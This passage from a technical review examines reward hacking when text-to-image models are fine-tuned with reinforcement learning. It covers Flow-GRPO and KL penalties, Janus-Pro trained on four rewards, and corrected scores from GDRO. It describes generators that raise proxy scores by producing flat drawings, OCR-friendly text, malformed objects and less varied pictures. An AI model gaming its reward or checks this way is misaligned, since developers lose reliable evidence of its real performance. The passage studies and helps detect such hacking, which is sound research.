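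The penalty for a change in velocity depends on when in sampling the change happens. Liu and colleagues set σ_t to a√(t/(1 − t)), with a = 0.7, which makes k_t, the factor in front of the velocity difference, proportional to (1 − t)/t. That ratio is 1/9 at t = 0.9 and 9 at t = 0.1, so for steps of equal length, the penalty for the same change is 81 times as large near the end of sampling as near the start. A sampler settles the layout of a picture early and its fine detail late, so the penalty is relatively small for moving a bench to the left of a bear and large for changing how the fur looks. That may be part of the reason the penalty interferes so little with GenEval.

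### Two models with the same score

Liu and colleagues also trained the model on two other rewards, the accuracy of text in the picture and PickScore. They then scored pictures generated from DrawBench, a separate set of mixed prompts. One of the scorers, DeQA, is a vision-language model that predicts how people would rate a picture's technical quality on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Final score on that reward | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
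|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

The two models trained on GenEval score about the same on it, but their DeQA scores differ by more than a point. Anyone who watched only the GenEval curve would probably choose the wrong model, because the score rises faster without the penalty. In the runs by He and colleagues, the model without a penalty had reached 0.95 after 2,000 steps, while one with a penalty of β = 0.01 (and without the division by the standard deviation) had reached 0.81.

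The damage follows from what each reward doesn't measure. GenEval doesn't measure realism, so the generator can lose texture and background without lowering its score, provided the detector still finds the objects. A text reward doesn't measure realism either. PickScore does measure how attractive a picture is, and training on it without a penalty left the DeQA score slightly above the original model's. But the pictures became less varied, and Liu and colleagues found that different starting noise led to nearly identical ones.

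None of the scorers in the last three columns was used in the GenEval training, so they could detect a loss that GenEval couldn't. But they measure something different from GenEval, and on different prompts. The fall in DeQA shows that picture quality dropped even on prompts unlike the training ones. It doesn't show that the pictures contained the wrong number of objects, and comparing two finished models can't show when the decline began. The run without a penalty meets the usual definition of overoptimization if the gold measure is picture quality, but it is unknown whether it does if the gold measure is how well the picture matches the prompt.

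### Why a penalty need not lower the score

A penalty that holds the model near its starting point might be expected to hold the GenEval score down too. It need not, because GenEval has a ceiling. Training with a penalty tries to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. If p is the distribution of the generator's pictures, p_ref the original distribution and R(x) the reward of picture x, the best possible distribution is

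$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β D_KL(p‖p*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at p = p*.

He and colleagues use the formula to compare two pictures. If both pictures have the same reward, the exponential terms cancel and the pictures keep the relative frequency they had in the original model. Suppose the original model makes 50 photographic pictures of four giraffes for every flat drawing of them, and all score 1. The ideal penalized model makes many more pictures of four giraffes than the original does, but still makes 50 photographic ones for every drawing.

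Without a penalty, any mixture of passing pictures earns full reward, so small biases in the scorer can determine which mixture the generator learns. If the detector recognizes 97% of correct flat drawings but only 92% of correct photographs, a generator that can change its style more easily than it can anticipate the detector's mistakes will earn more reward by making flat drawings. Such a bias is plausible because GenEval's counting check needs high-confidence boxes, and plain, well-separated objects are easier to detect. But Liu and colleagues did not measure it. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that, with another training method, a KL penalty that adapts during training led to fewer white backgrounds while the reward stayed high.

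The formula also shows that the KL penalty can't reduce the share of wrong pictures among those the scorer accepts. With a pass-or-fail reward and a very small β, the ideal model behaves as if we sampled from the original model until the scorer accepted a picture, so that share stays the same. In the earlier example of an imperfect checker, 31% of the accepted pictures are wrong, and a KL penalty would not change that.

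### The loss of variety

Throwing away failing pictures should leave most of the variety among the correct ones. Actual training came nowhere near this. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, tested the first GenEval checkpoint that Liu and colleagues had released. They generated 64 pictures for each prompt and measured variety with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity:

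$$\mathrm{Div}=\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\left[1-z(x)^{\top}z(x')\right]$$

Here x and x′ are two images generated from the same prompt, and z(x) is the DreamSim embedding of x, scaled to length 1. If the two embeddings are identical, their dot product is 1 and the diversity is 0. Diversity fell from 0.302 for the original model to 0.155 for the tuned one on GenEval prompts, and from 0.274 to 0.189 on DrawBench.

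Passaro and colleagues do not say whether this checkpoint was trained with a KL penalty. It almost certainly was, because its ImageReward on DrawBench was 1.013, close to the 1.03 that Liu and colleagues report with the penalty and far from the 0.44 they report without it.

Mistakes such as the wrong number of clocks or a bench on the wrong side make a set of images more varied, so removing them explains some of the lost variety, but not all of it. Passaro and colleagues trained other versions of the same model to a GenEval score of 0.95 with an added reward for variety or for staying close to the original model's range of images, and these versions reached diversity values of 0.199 to 0.218. The drop on DrawBench also covers many prompts that don't test the number or position of objects.

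The direction of the KL divergence helps to explain why the penalty allows this. It averages over the tuned model's own pictures, so it penalizes making unusual pictures but hardly penalizes ceasing to make ordinary ones. A model that kept only a tenth of the original's range, in the original proportions, would have a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Picking the best of 16 pictures gives a divergence of 1.84 nats. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes DDRL, which reverses the direction and averages over a fixed set of training data instead, so that dropping any kind of picture in that set incurs a large penalty. Passaro and colleagues also criticize the usual penalty because it acts on the steps of the sampler, and the sum over the steps is only an upper bound on the divergence between the finished pictures. The model is therefore penalized for taking a new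 route even to the same pictures.

ImageReward scores one picture at a time, so it cannot detect this loss of diversity. In a run by Passaro and colleagues with RAM, a newer and faster training method, ImageReward on the GenEval prompts rose from 0.84 to 1.12 in the first 30 training steps, while diversity fell by about 40%, from 0.302 to 0.179.

### Is a KL penalty just a way of stopping early?

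Liu and colleagues claim that penalizing their image model achieves more than training it without the penalty and stopping sooner. The penalized run moves away from the original model more slowly, but they say that with more training time it reaches the same reward as the other run and keeps its picture quality. Gao and colleagues had found that for language models, the penalty did roughly the same thing as stopping sooner.

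Testing the claim requires comparing runs at equal reward. After 2,000 steps, the penalized run by He and colleagues had much better images than the comparable run without a penalty, with an ImageReward of 0.97 against 0.79. But its GenEval score was lower, at 0.81 against 0.94, so stopping the run without a penalty early might have given the same result. The figures from Liu and colleagues are more informative, because both of their models score 0.95 on GenEval but differ by 1.24 points on DeQA. If the penalty only delayed the decline in image quality, the two models should have had equally poor quality at the same GenEval score.

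That comparison may still include damage that a developer could have avoided by stopping at the right moment, because a run can stay at 0.95 for a long time while its pictures deteriorate. Passaro and colleagues avoided this problem in their RAM runs by evaluating the first checkpoint at which each run reached 0.95. They measured drift with the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of image features between the tuned and original models. Drift averaged 133 with the weakest penalty, 117 with twice that penalty and 113 with three times that penalty, while diversity rose from 0.163 to 0.170 and 0.184. With four times the weakest penalty, the runs peaked and then declined, and not all of them reached 0.95. These results support Liu and colleagues on drift, although the three runs with the weakest penalty varied a lot and the gain in diversity was small.

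The formula for the ideal distribution suggests why stopping early and adding a penalty have different effects. Stopping early limits how far the model moves but doesn't influence the direction, so the model keeps whatever side effects it has picked up by then. A penalty keeps pulling the model towards the original after the reward has levelled off. Any change that doesn't help the score then only increases the penalty, so training can undo it. Stopping early may also end training while the generator could still improve, as the supplement to *GRPO-Guard* (2026) points out.

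Tests on other generators mostly favour a moderate KL penalty. In *dFlowGRPO* (2026), which trained a different type of flow model on GenEval, a penalty improved most of the other scores on DrawBench. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained a version of FLUX.2 on several rewards at once and found that a moderate penalty reduced early hacking without lowering the final value of any reward. The way training assigns credit to steps and groups also matters. *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (2025) changed it and reached 0.97 on GenEval without a penalty. Its average over five quality and preference scores was 9% higher than that of Flow-GRPO without a penalty.

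He and colleagues tried to avoid the loss of speed by applying the penalty only to suspicious pictures. Their method ranks each picture within its batch by the training reward, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. It penalizes roughly the tenth of the pictures whose rank on the training reward is furthest above their rank on the other two. It also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the tuned one, and favours pictures that differ from the rest of their group. After 2,000 steps, the GenEval score and the ImageReward score were both 0.95. The ImageReward score is not a held-out result, because ImageReward helped to decide which pictures to penalize. Measured by HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, the method prevented most but not all of the harm. Its pictures scored 9.27, compared with 6.73 for the run with no penalty and 9.70 for the original model.

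### What the generator learned

A generator could score 0.95 by learning tricks that work only for the objects and numbers in its training prompts. Liu and colleagues checked for this in three ways. They trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others, trained on counts of two to four and tested on five and six, and ran the tuned model on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different prompts and its own scorers.

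| Test | Original | Tuned | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object classes not in the reward training | 0.64 | 0.90 | GenEval, as in training |
| Five or six objects | 0.13 | 0.48 | GenEval, as in training |
| T2I-CompBench++, 2D-spatial | 0.29 | 0.54 | A different object detector |
| T2I-CompBench++, texture | 0.73 | 0.72 | A VQA model |

The tests with new objects and higher counts rule out simple memorization, because a generator that had only learned how to arrange giraffes would not improve on objects that were in its original training but not in its reward training. But the detector that scored both tests also supplied the reward. If the generator had found a style that makes this detector count too leniently, the style would work for toothbrushes as well as for giraffes. Generalization to new prompts is therefore compatible with both real learning and reward hacking.

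T2I-CompBench++ provides better evidence. Its 2D-spatial score nearly doubled, and it uses the UniDet detector instead of GenEval's Mask2Former. Tricks that exploit one network's quirks would be unlikely to carry over so well. But the two scorers are only partly independent, because both find boxes and compare their positions, and both detectors were trained on COCO photographs. A generator that draws two plain objects far apart will do well with either. The texture score comes from a VQA model, which works quite differently. That score fell slightly, which is consistent with a reward that did not measure texture, but the fall is too small to show much on its own.

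He and colleagues extended the counting test by training on one to nine objects and testing on ten and eleven. The original model was right 1% of the time on ten objects. After 2,000 steps, a run with no penalty was right 77% of the time on the trained counts and 28% on ten objects. With β = 0.01, the figures were 56% and 27%. Removing the penalty therefore added 21 points on the trained counts but only one on ten objects. This is what one would expect if part of the additional gain was specific to the training prompts, though ten objects may be beyond this generator for other reasons.

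### How much reward hacking was there?

Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that "very little reward hacking occurred", meaning that rewards rose without appreciable losses in quality or diversity. Their picture-quality figures for the version with the KL penalty largely support this. DeQA fell by only 0.06 and ImageReward rose, although the aesthetic score dropped from 5.39 to 5.25. The statement is not true of the version without the penalty, and *GRPO-Guard* (2025) and *GDRO* (2026) later reported severe hacking in their own Flow-GRPO runs, with some pictures turning into almost flat drawings. Passaro and colleagues also found that diversity halved, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

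*Flow-GRPO* is also more cautious in its limitations section than in its abstract, acknowledging that the penalty makes training longer and that hacking still occurred with some prompts. Liu and colleagues do not report how often it occurred, so "very little" may be accurate for the average quality scores even if the generator fails badly on some prompts.

Liu and colleagues' definition of hacking leaves out the most direct form, an image that passes GenEval but doesn't show what the prompt asked for. Detecting this requires people to check the images against the prompts, and the study had no human gold measure of prompt accuracy. ImageReward can't replace human raters, because Kim and colleagues found that it performed close to chance on prompts for six objects. The nearest human evidence is Bhatnagar's comparison on the same base model, where people also saw an advantage for the tuned generator,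 but a smaller one than the detector-based judge measured.

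## Janus-Pro: one generator trained on four rewards and scored on many

Liu and colleagues varied the penalty while keeping the reward fixed. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues instead trained separate copies of one generator on four different rewards and scored every copy with the same evaluators. Each reward changed the pictures differently, but all four left malformed objects, such as distorted tennis rackets, which most of the evaluators detected poorly.

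The generator was Janus-Pro, built by Chen, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek (*Janus-Pro*, 2025). It is autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture as a sequence of tokens, each depending on the ones before. Each picture measures 384 × 384 pixels and each token covers a block of 16 × 16, so the model chooses 576 tokens from a codebook of 16,384. Because the probability of each choice is known, reinforcement learning doesn't need the noise that Liu and colleagues had to add. Hong and colleagues ran their main experiments on the version with about one billion parameters (1B) and repeated them on a larger one (7B).

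### The four rewards

The first reward was HPS (Human Preference Score), a preference model like PickScore. The second came from Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for any object named in text. The third was the ORM (outcome reward model), a vision-language scorer, and the fourth combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

The training prompts came from Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, who had collected 6,786 of them for a similar experiment. Their own run took 1,600 training steps, with eight pictures per prompt. They define the detector reward as

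$$R_{\text{det}}=\begin{cases}0.6\,R_{\text{spatial}}+0.4\,\dfrac{1}{K}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\text{object } i \text{ found}] & \text{if the prompt gives a position}\\[2mm] \dfrac{1}{K}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat n_i=n_i] & \text{if it gives a number}\\[2mm] \dfrac{1}{K}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\text{object } i \text{ found}] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here K is the number of objects named in the prompt, n_i the requested number of object i, and n̂_i the number detected. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. R_spatial is 1 if the objects are far enough apart in the right direction and 0 if the direction is wrong. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", a picture with both objects in the right places earns 1, and one with the handbag on the wrong side earns 0.4. The formula does not depend on the handbag's shape.

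Like VQAScore, the ORM answers a single question about the whole prompt and bases its score on the probability of "yes", but its training labels came from a detector. *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* (2025) generated pictures for 13,000 templated prompts, labelled each one "yes" or "no" with GenEval's own metric, and fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision on 288,000 of these examples. The ORM therefore learned to reproduce results that depend on object labels, boxes and colours.

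### Training reward against evaluator

Hong and colleagues tracked nine scores during training: HPS, the detector, the ORM, an aesthetic predictor, DeQA, PickScore, VQAScore, a general reward model called UnifiedReward, and their own artifact detector, ArtifactReward. They report that training the 7B model on the detector raised the detector and ORM scores but not HPS, DeQA or the aesthetic score. Given how the ORM was trained, the rise in its score is weak evidence that the pictures had improved.

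The published curves each cover a single category of prompt. For the 1B model, the detector curve uses spatial prompts and the ORM curve uses colour prompts, so the two describe different pictures. The finished models are easier to compare, because Hong and colleagues also scored them on three benchmarks whose judges had no part in the training rewards:

- LMM4LMM has two fine-tuned judges. One rates perception (clarity, authenticity and aesthetics) and the other rates correspondence with the prompt.
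- EvalAlign rates faithfulness, meaning how well the things in a picture agree with reality.
- *WISE* (2025) tests world knowledge with prompts such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", which calls for mooncakes. GPT-4o marks each picture from 0 to 2 for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

In the table, ↑ and ↓ mark changes of more than 0.01 from the untuned model, and = marks smaller ones. The first three scores are for the 1B model, and the last three are WISE scores for the 7B model.

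| Training reward | Perception (1B) | Correspondence (1B) | Faithfulness (1B) | Consistency (7B) | Realism (7B) | Aesthetics (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.506 | 0.764 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.424 ↑ | 0.507 = | 0.757 = | 0.416 ↓ | 0.475 ↓ | 0.653 ↑ |
| Detector | 0.423 ↑ | 0.537 ↑ | 0.783 ↑ | 0.445 ↑ | 0.517 ↓ | 0.544 = |
| ORM | 0.435 ↑ | 0.542 ↑ | 0.756 = | 0.442 = | 0.580 ↑ | 0.598 ↑ |
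| HPS + detector | 0.448 ↑ | 0.537 ↑ | 0.784 ↑ | 0.478 ↑ | 0.570 ↑ | 0.676 ↑ |

HPS produced the most uneven result, raising the aesthetic score by 0.10 and lowering realism by 0.07 without making the pictures match their prompts any better. The detector improved the match but lowered realism somewhat. Combining the two rewards raised all six benchmark scores, including realism.

Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026), in *MIRO*, found a similar pattern without reinforcement learning. They gave the generator each training picture's reward score as an extra input during its original training, then asked for the highest score when generating. Compared with a model given no reward input, a model conditioned only on aesthetic quality had a higher aesthetic score (6.65, up from 5.18) but a lower GenEval score (33%, down from 52%). Five other models, each conditioned on a single reward that compares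 the picture with the text, scored 56% or 57% on GenEval. A model conditioned on seven rewards together scored 57% and kept most of the aesthetic gain, at 6.28. The narrowness therefore seems to come largely from the reward rather than the training algorithm.

### What each reward did to the pictures

Training on HPS gave the pictures vivid colours, dramatic lighting and busy backgrounds. Hong and colleagues attribute this to HPS scoring striking colour more highly, and found that training increased the effect until the pictures looked over-saturated and unreal. Adding the detector did not remove the saturation, which fits the table, where training on the combined reward gave the highest aesthetic score.

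The detector and ORM rewards led to plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle. Like GenEval's checks, neither reward gives credit for anything more. Hong and colleagues describe these pictures as flatter and less varied. Jiang and colleagues measured variety on the 7B model with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains. For ten pictures per prompt, training lowered the score from 6.98 to 6.26. In another version, where the generator first wrote a description of the scene, the score rose to 8.20. Their reward combined HPS, a detector and a VQA model, so the drop is not specific to detectors.

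### Malformed objects

With all four rewards, the tuned models also produced what Hong and colleagues call structural artifacts, which have little to do with colour or layout. For "a photo of a cup above a tennis racket", the models drew rackets that could not exist. Other pictures had duplicated limbs or broken outlines, and one joined a human body to a bear's head.

To test whether reward models detect such faults, they collected pairs of pictures for the same prompt, in which people had judged one picture to be free of artifacts and the other to contain them. A reward model got 1 point if it scored the clean picture higher, half a point for a tie and 0 if it scored the faulty one higher. The table gives the results for 202 pairs. MANIQA predicts technical image quality.

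| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

No existing reward model exceeded 0.68 accuracy, and models with similar accuracies can fail in different ways. The detector's main weakness is that it usually misses the fault. It gave a tie on 143 pairs, but on the other 59 it scored the clean picture higher 78% of the time. HPS never gave a tie, but it scored the clean picture higher in only 108 of 202 pairs. If the pairs were independent, a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA tended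 to score the faulty pictures higher.

If a scorer gives a sound racket and a broken one the same score, the generator has no reason to prefer the sound one, and a KL penalty would at best keep the two in their original proportions. A scorer that tends to rate faulty pictures higher is more dangerous, because training on it could make them more common. HPS scored the faulty picture higher in all four example pairs that Hong and colleagues print, although it did slightly better than chance overall.

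The detector reward may also have encouraged merging in some cases. Jiang and colleagues write that when two objects lie in the right direction but too close together, the spatial score is the overlap between their boxes divided by the total area the boxes cover. A picture in which the person and the bear overlap heavily then scores higher than one in which they barely touch. Well-separated objects still score highest, and nobody has tested whether this rule contributed to the merged figures.

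### Agreement between scorers can come from a shared omission

If a developer trains on the detector and uses the ORM as a check, a rise in both scores may mean that more pictures contain the right objects, but it is weak evidence that those objects are well formed. The detector tied on 143 of the 202 pairs and the ORM on 149, so on at least 90 pairs both tied and missed the fault.

Adding scorers helps only if one of them responds to the missing quality. HPS differs from the detector in model type and training data, but it performed close to chance on this test. Jiang and colleagues had proposed averaging several rewards partly to stop the generator from exploiting any one of them. In Hong and colleagues' results, averaging limited the faults specific to each reward but did not remove the malformed objects, because none of the rewards reliably penalized them.

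A developer who suspects that the rewards ignore some quality can run a test like the one with 202 pairs, which takes little work. The developer collects pairs of pictures that differ in that quality and counts how often each scorer prefers the better one. This measures the omission directly, which correlations between scorers over ordinary pictures cannot do.

### Building a reward for the missing quality

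Hong and colleagues then built ArtifactReward from about 200 labelled images. It uses an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Only the instruction given to it is learned. The reward is

$$R_{\text{artifact}}=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{no}}+p_{\text{yes}}}$$

where p_yes and p_no are the probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" when asked whether the picture contains artifacts.

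The search began with a short, clumsy question about whether anything in the image looked unrealistic. In each round, the program collected the images misclassified under the current instruction and had a language model reflect on the errors and write revised instructions. It then scored every candidate instruction by how much probability the correct labels received, and kept the best few for the next round. One resulting instruction is to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements.

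ArtifactReward was right on 161 of the 202 pairs, tied on 2 and wrong on 39, for an accuracy of 0.80. This is well above ImageReward's 0.68, but ArtifactReward still scores the faulty picture higher in about one pair in five, and its accuracy would be overstated on any images that were also used to choose the instruction. *MagicMirror* (2025) pursued the same goal at greater expense, training an evaluator on a large set of human-labelled images.

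Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each of the original rewards and trained again. The table shows the effect on the 7B model's WISE scores. The total is 70% consistency, 20% realism and 10% aesthetics.

| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.416 → 0.426 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 | 0.451 → 0.488 |
| Detector | 0.445 → 0.447 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 | 0.469 → 0.494 |
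| ORM | 0.442 → 0.467 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 | 0.485 → 0.512 |
| HPS + detector | 0.478 → 0.478 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 | 0.516 → 0.523 |

Realism rose in every case, most under HPS, where it had fallen furthest. Consistency changed much less. Aesthetics dropped in both runs that used HPS, probably because the colours became less intense. GPT-4o gave all these scores, and ArtifactReward is built on another vision-language model, so some of the gain in realism could reflect biases the two models share. The effect on LMM4LMM was smaller and less regular. For the 7B model trained on HPS and the detector, perception fell from 0.462 to 0.456.

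### Can hacking be pervasive if the benchmarks rise?

Hong and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is pervasive in this kind of training. Yet every reward raised the 1B model's WISE total above that of the untuned model, even without ArtifactReward. Results were more mixed on the 7B model, where the total started at 0.469, rose to 0.485 with the ORM and 0.516 with HPS and the detector together, stayed the same with the detector alone, and fell to 0.451 with HPS alone.

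A total score can rise even when one of its components falls. With the detector as the reward, the 7B model gained 0.0105 in consistency and lost 0.03 in realism. After weighting, the gain in consistency added about 0.007 to the WISE total, and the losses in realism and aesthetics together subtracted about as much, so the total did not change. The detector run therefore made the model worse if realism is the gold measure, but made no difference if the gold measure is the WISE total.

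The malformed objects count as reward hacking only if such faults became more common or more severe during training. For the 7B model, Hong and colleagues report that no reward effectively reduced artifacts, which is a weaker finding. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Janus-Pro's pictures lacked fine detail before any reward training, because of their low resolution and the information lost in converting them to tokens. Some of the broken rackets may therefore reflect flaws the original model already had.

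The EvalAlign results support the same conclusion. Faithfulness on the 1B model hardly changed under HPS or the ORM and rose by about 0.02 under the other two rewards. Adding ArtifactReward raised faithfulness much further, from 0.757 to 0.930 under HPS and from 0.756 to 0.914 under the ORM. The generator could evidently draw more plausible objects, but the original rewards did little to encourage this. (The 7B figures are harder to use because the rows for the detector and for HPS with the detector are identical to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.) So there is stronger evidence that training left malformed objects uncorrected because the rewards barely penalized them than that it produced them by exploiting an error in the rewards. The loss of realism under HPS is better evidence of hacking, because the proxy reward rose while a separate score fell below its starting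 point.

Janus-Pro is also a weak generator by current standards. Its 1B version scored between about 0.28 and 0.40 on WISE in these experiments, while *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports 0.80 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and 0.89 for a modified version of the open model Qwen-Image. A weak model has more room to improve at following the prompt while its objects stay malformed. Comparisons across studies are rough, because even for the same untuned 7B model, Jiang and colleagues report a WISE score of 0.35 and Hong and colleagues report 0.47.

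People labelled the pairs of clean and faulty pictures, but Hong and colleagues did not ask people to judge the final models. If human annotators counted malformed objects in pictures generated before and after training, the counts would show whether the rewards made such objects more common.

The closest human evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who had eight graduate students rank pictures from four differently trained 7B models by visual appeal alone. First place earned 3 points and last place none. The model trained only on a VQA reward averaged 0.22 points, so it came last almost every time, although it had the highest score of any version on the complex prompts of the benchmark T2I-CompBench. Another model trained on a single reward (the detector according to the text, but the ORM according to the results table) averaged 1.78. The model trained on HPS and the detector averaged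 1.94, and the one trained on those two plus the VQA reward averaged 2.06. The students did not rank pictures from the untuned model, so the rankings don't show that training on the VQA reward made the pictures worse.

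## GDRO and GRPO-Guard: building a second score to find the turning point

Researchers need a second score, computed repeatedly during a training run, to find the point where the proxy reward and image quality diverge. *GDRO* and *GRPO-Guard* each built such a score from existing reward models. Both found that Flow-GRPO, the training method of Liu and colleagues, kept raising its reward after the second score had begun to fall. How much we can trust the turning point depends on how each team built its second score.

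### What people saw in the text-rendering task

The *GDRO* team (January 2026) tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on GenEval and on a text-rendering task. In the second task, an optical character recognition (OCR) program reads the writing in the picture, and the reward is

$$r=\max\left(1-\frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\,0\right)$$

where N_ref is the number of characters the prompt asked for and N_e is the smallest number of single-character edits that would correct what the program read. If the prompt asks for "speed" and the program reads "sped", the reward is 0.8.

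In a user study on this task, the team showed 21 people 20 sets of four pictures, one each from the untuned model, two Flow-GRPO checkpoints and a model tuned with the team's own method. For each set, people picked a winner on three criteria or called a tie between the tuned models. The table gives the shares of the 420 votes.

| Model | OCR score | Text accuracy | Match with prompt | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
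| Untuned FLUX.1-dev | 0.58 | 1.90% | 26.67% | 33.10% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.48% | 33.10% | 33.81% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier checkpoint | 0.87 | 3.81% | 16.90% | 17.86% |
| Flow-GRPO, later checkpoint | 0.95 | 6.19% | 9.52% | 8.09% |
| Tie between tuned models | – | 82.62% | 13.81% | 7.14% |

People mostly saw no difference in text accuracy between models scoring 0.87 and 0.95. One example suggests that part of the later gain came from making the text easier for the OCR program to read. The GDRO model wrote the requested text correctly but at a slant, and the program scored it only 0.50. Flow-GRPO drew the same text large and straight, which got a full score but crowded out the rest of the scene.

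Twenty sets are too few to rule out a small real gain in accuracy, since most pictures at these scores already contain the right text. The result on quality is clearer, because the untuned model got 139 quality votes and the two Flow-GRPO checkpoints got 109 combined. Its lead therefore doesn't come only from the checkpoints' similar pictures splitting the vote when people choose one of four.

### The corrected score

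The team did not run a user study on GenEval. There they relied on UnifiedReward, which rates a picture from 1 to 5 for alignment (its match with the prompt), coherence and style. They combined its ratings with the proxy reward in a corrected score:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=r\,(\hat u-3)+0.2$$

Here r is the proxy reward and û is the average UnifiedReward rating. The team subtracted 3 because û mostly lay between 3 and 4, and added 0.2 to make the charts easier to draw. û averages all three ratings for text rendering, but only coherence and style for GenEval.

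| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | Untuned | Step 680 | Step 920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval score (proxy) | 0.618 | 0.852 | 0.893 |
| Alignment | 3.297 | 3.436 | 3.446 |
| Coherence | 3.619 | 3.532 | 3.506 |
| Style | 3.238 | 3.114 | 3.086 |
| Corrected score | 0.465 | 0.476 | 0.464 |
| GPU-hours | – | 250 | 340 |

At step 920, the unrounded ratings for coherence and style are 3.5055 and 3.0860, so û is 3.29575. The corrected score is 0.8934 × 0.29575 + 0.2 = 0.4642, which matches the published value. The last 240 steps took 90 GPU-hours and raised the proxy by 0.04, while the corrected score fell back to the untuned model's score. The team put the peak of the plotted curve at about 100 GPU-hours, which is roughly step 270 at this run's pace, so both checkpoints come after it.

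### Why alignment rose while detail disappeared

By step 920, many of the pictures had become almost flat drawings, yet the alignment rating was higher than ever. *GDRO* attributes this to the prompts. The prompt "A photo of two trains" mentions no station, landscape or weather, so a picture of two plain trains on an empty background matches it completely. Alignment rose as more pictures contained the right objects, and the loss of detail could not lower it.

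The text-rendering prompts describe whole scenes, such as a penguin exhibit with a sign, "surrounded by playful penguins and curious visitors". A picture filled by the sign leaves out much of that scene. On this task, alignment rose from 3.257 to 3.288 at the earlier Flow-GRPO checkpoint, then dropped to 3.116 at the later one. The same evaluator could detect the loss of detail when the prompts mentioned those details.

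The prompts may be only part of the explanation. On the more varied DrawBench prompts, CLIPScore rose slightly in He and colleagues' unpenalized GenEval run, from 28.2 to 28.4, while HPSv3 dropped sharply. A score for how well a picture matches its text can evidently fail to reflect a large loss of quality on ordinary prompts too.

### How far the turning point depends on the formula

The corrected score falls when the percentage drop in û − 3 is larger than the percentage rise in the proxy. Between steps 680 and 920, the proxy rose by 4.9% and û − 3 fell by 8.5%. If the team had subtracted 1, the bottom of the rating scale, the quality term would have fallen by only 1.2% and the corrected score would have risen, as it would have with any constant below about 2.73. The added 0.2 raises the whole curve without moving the turning point.

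The corrected score also depends on which ratings it includes. With alignment included, as in the text-rendering task, it would have risen from 0.507 to 0.509. The team left alignment out of the GenEval version after seeing that it rose along with the hacking. They had a sound reason, since alignment doesn't measure detail that the prompts omit. But because they chose the score's components for moving in the expected direction, the score isn't independent evidence of that direction.

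The text-rendering result is more robust. Between the two Flow-GRPO checkpoints, the corrected score fell from 0.548 to 0.481. It would also have fallen with coherence and style alone, and for any subtracted constant above about 2.2.

The corrected score puts the later Flow-GRPO checkpoint (0.481) above the untuned model (0.449), but people in the user study chose the untuned model's pictures four times as often for quality and almost three times as often for matching the prompt. The average UnifiedReward rating without the proxy fits the quality votes much better. It is 3.43 for the untuned model, 3.42 for GDRO, and 3.40 and 3.29 for the two Flow-GRPO checkpoints. This order matches the quality votes, except that the top two models are nearly tied on both measures. With only four models this is weak support, but it suggests that UnifiedReward can track quality and that the problem comes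 from multiplying it by the proxy.

The corrected score therefore turns where the loss in quality begins to outweigh the gain in the proxy, with the constant 3 setting their relative weight. This can come after quality has started to fall. On GenEval, the average of coherence and style had already dropped from 3.43 to 3.32 by step 680, and lost only another 0.03 by step 920.

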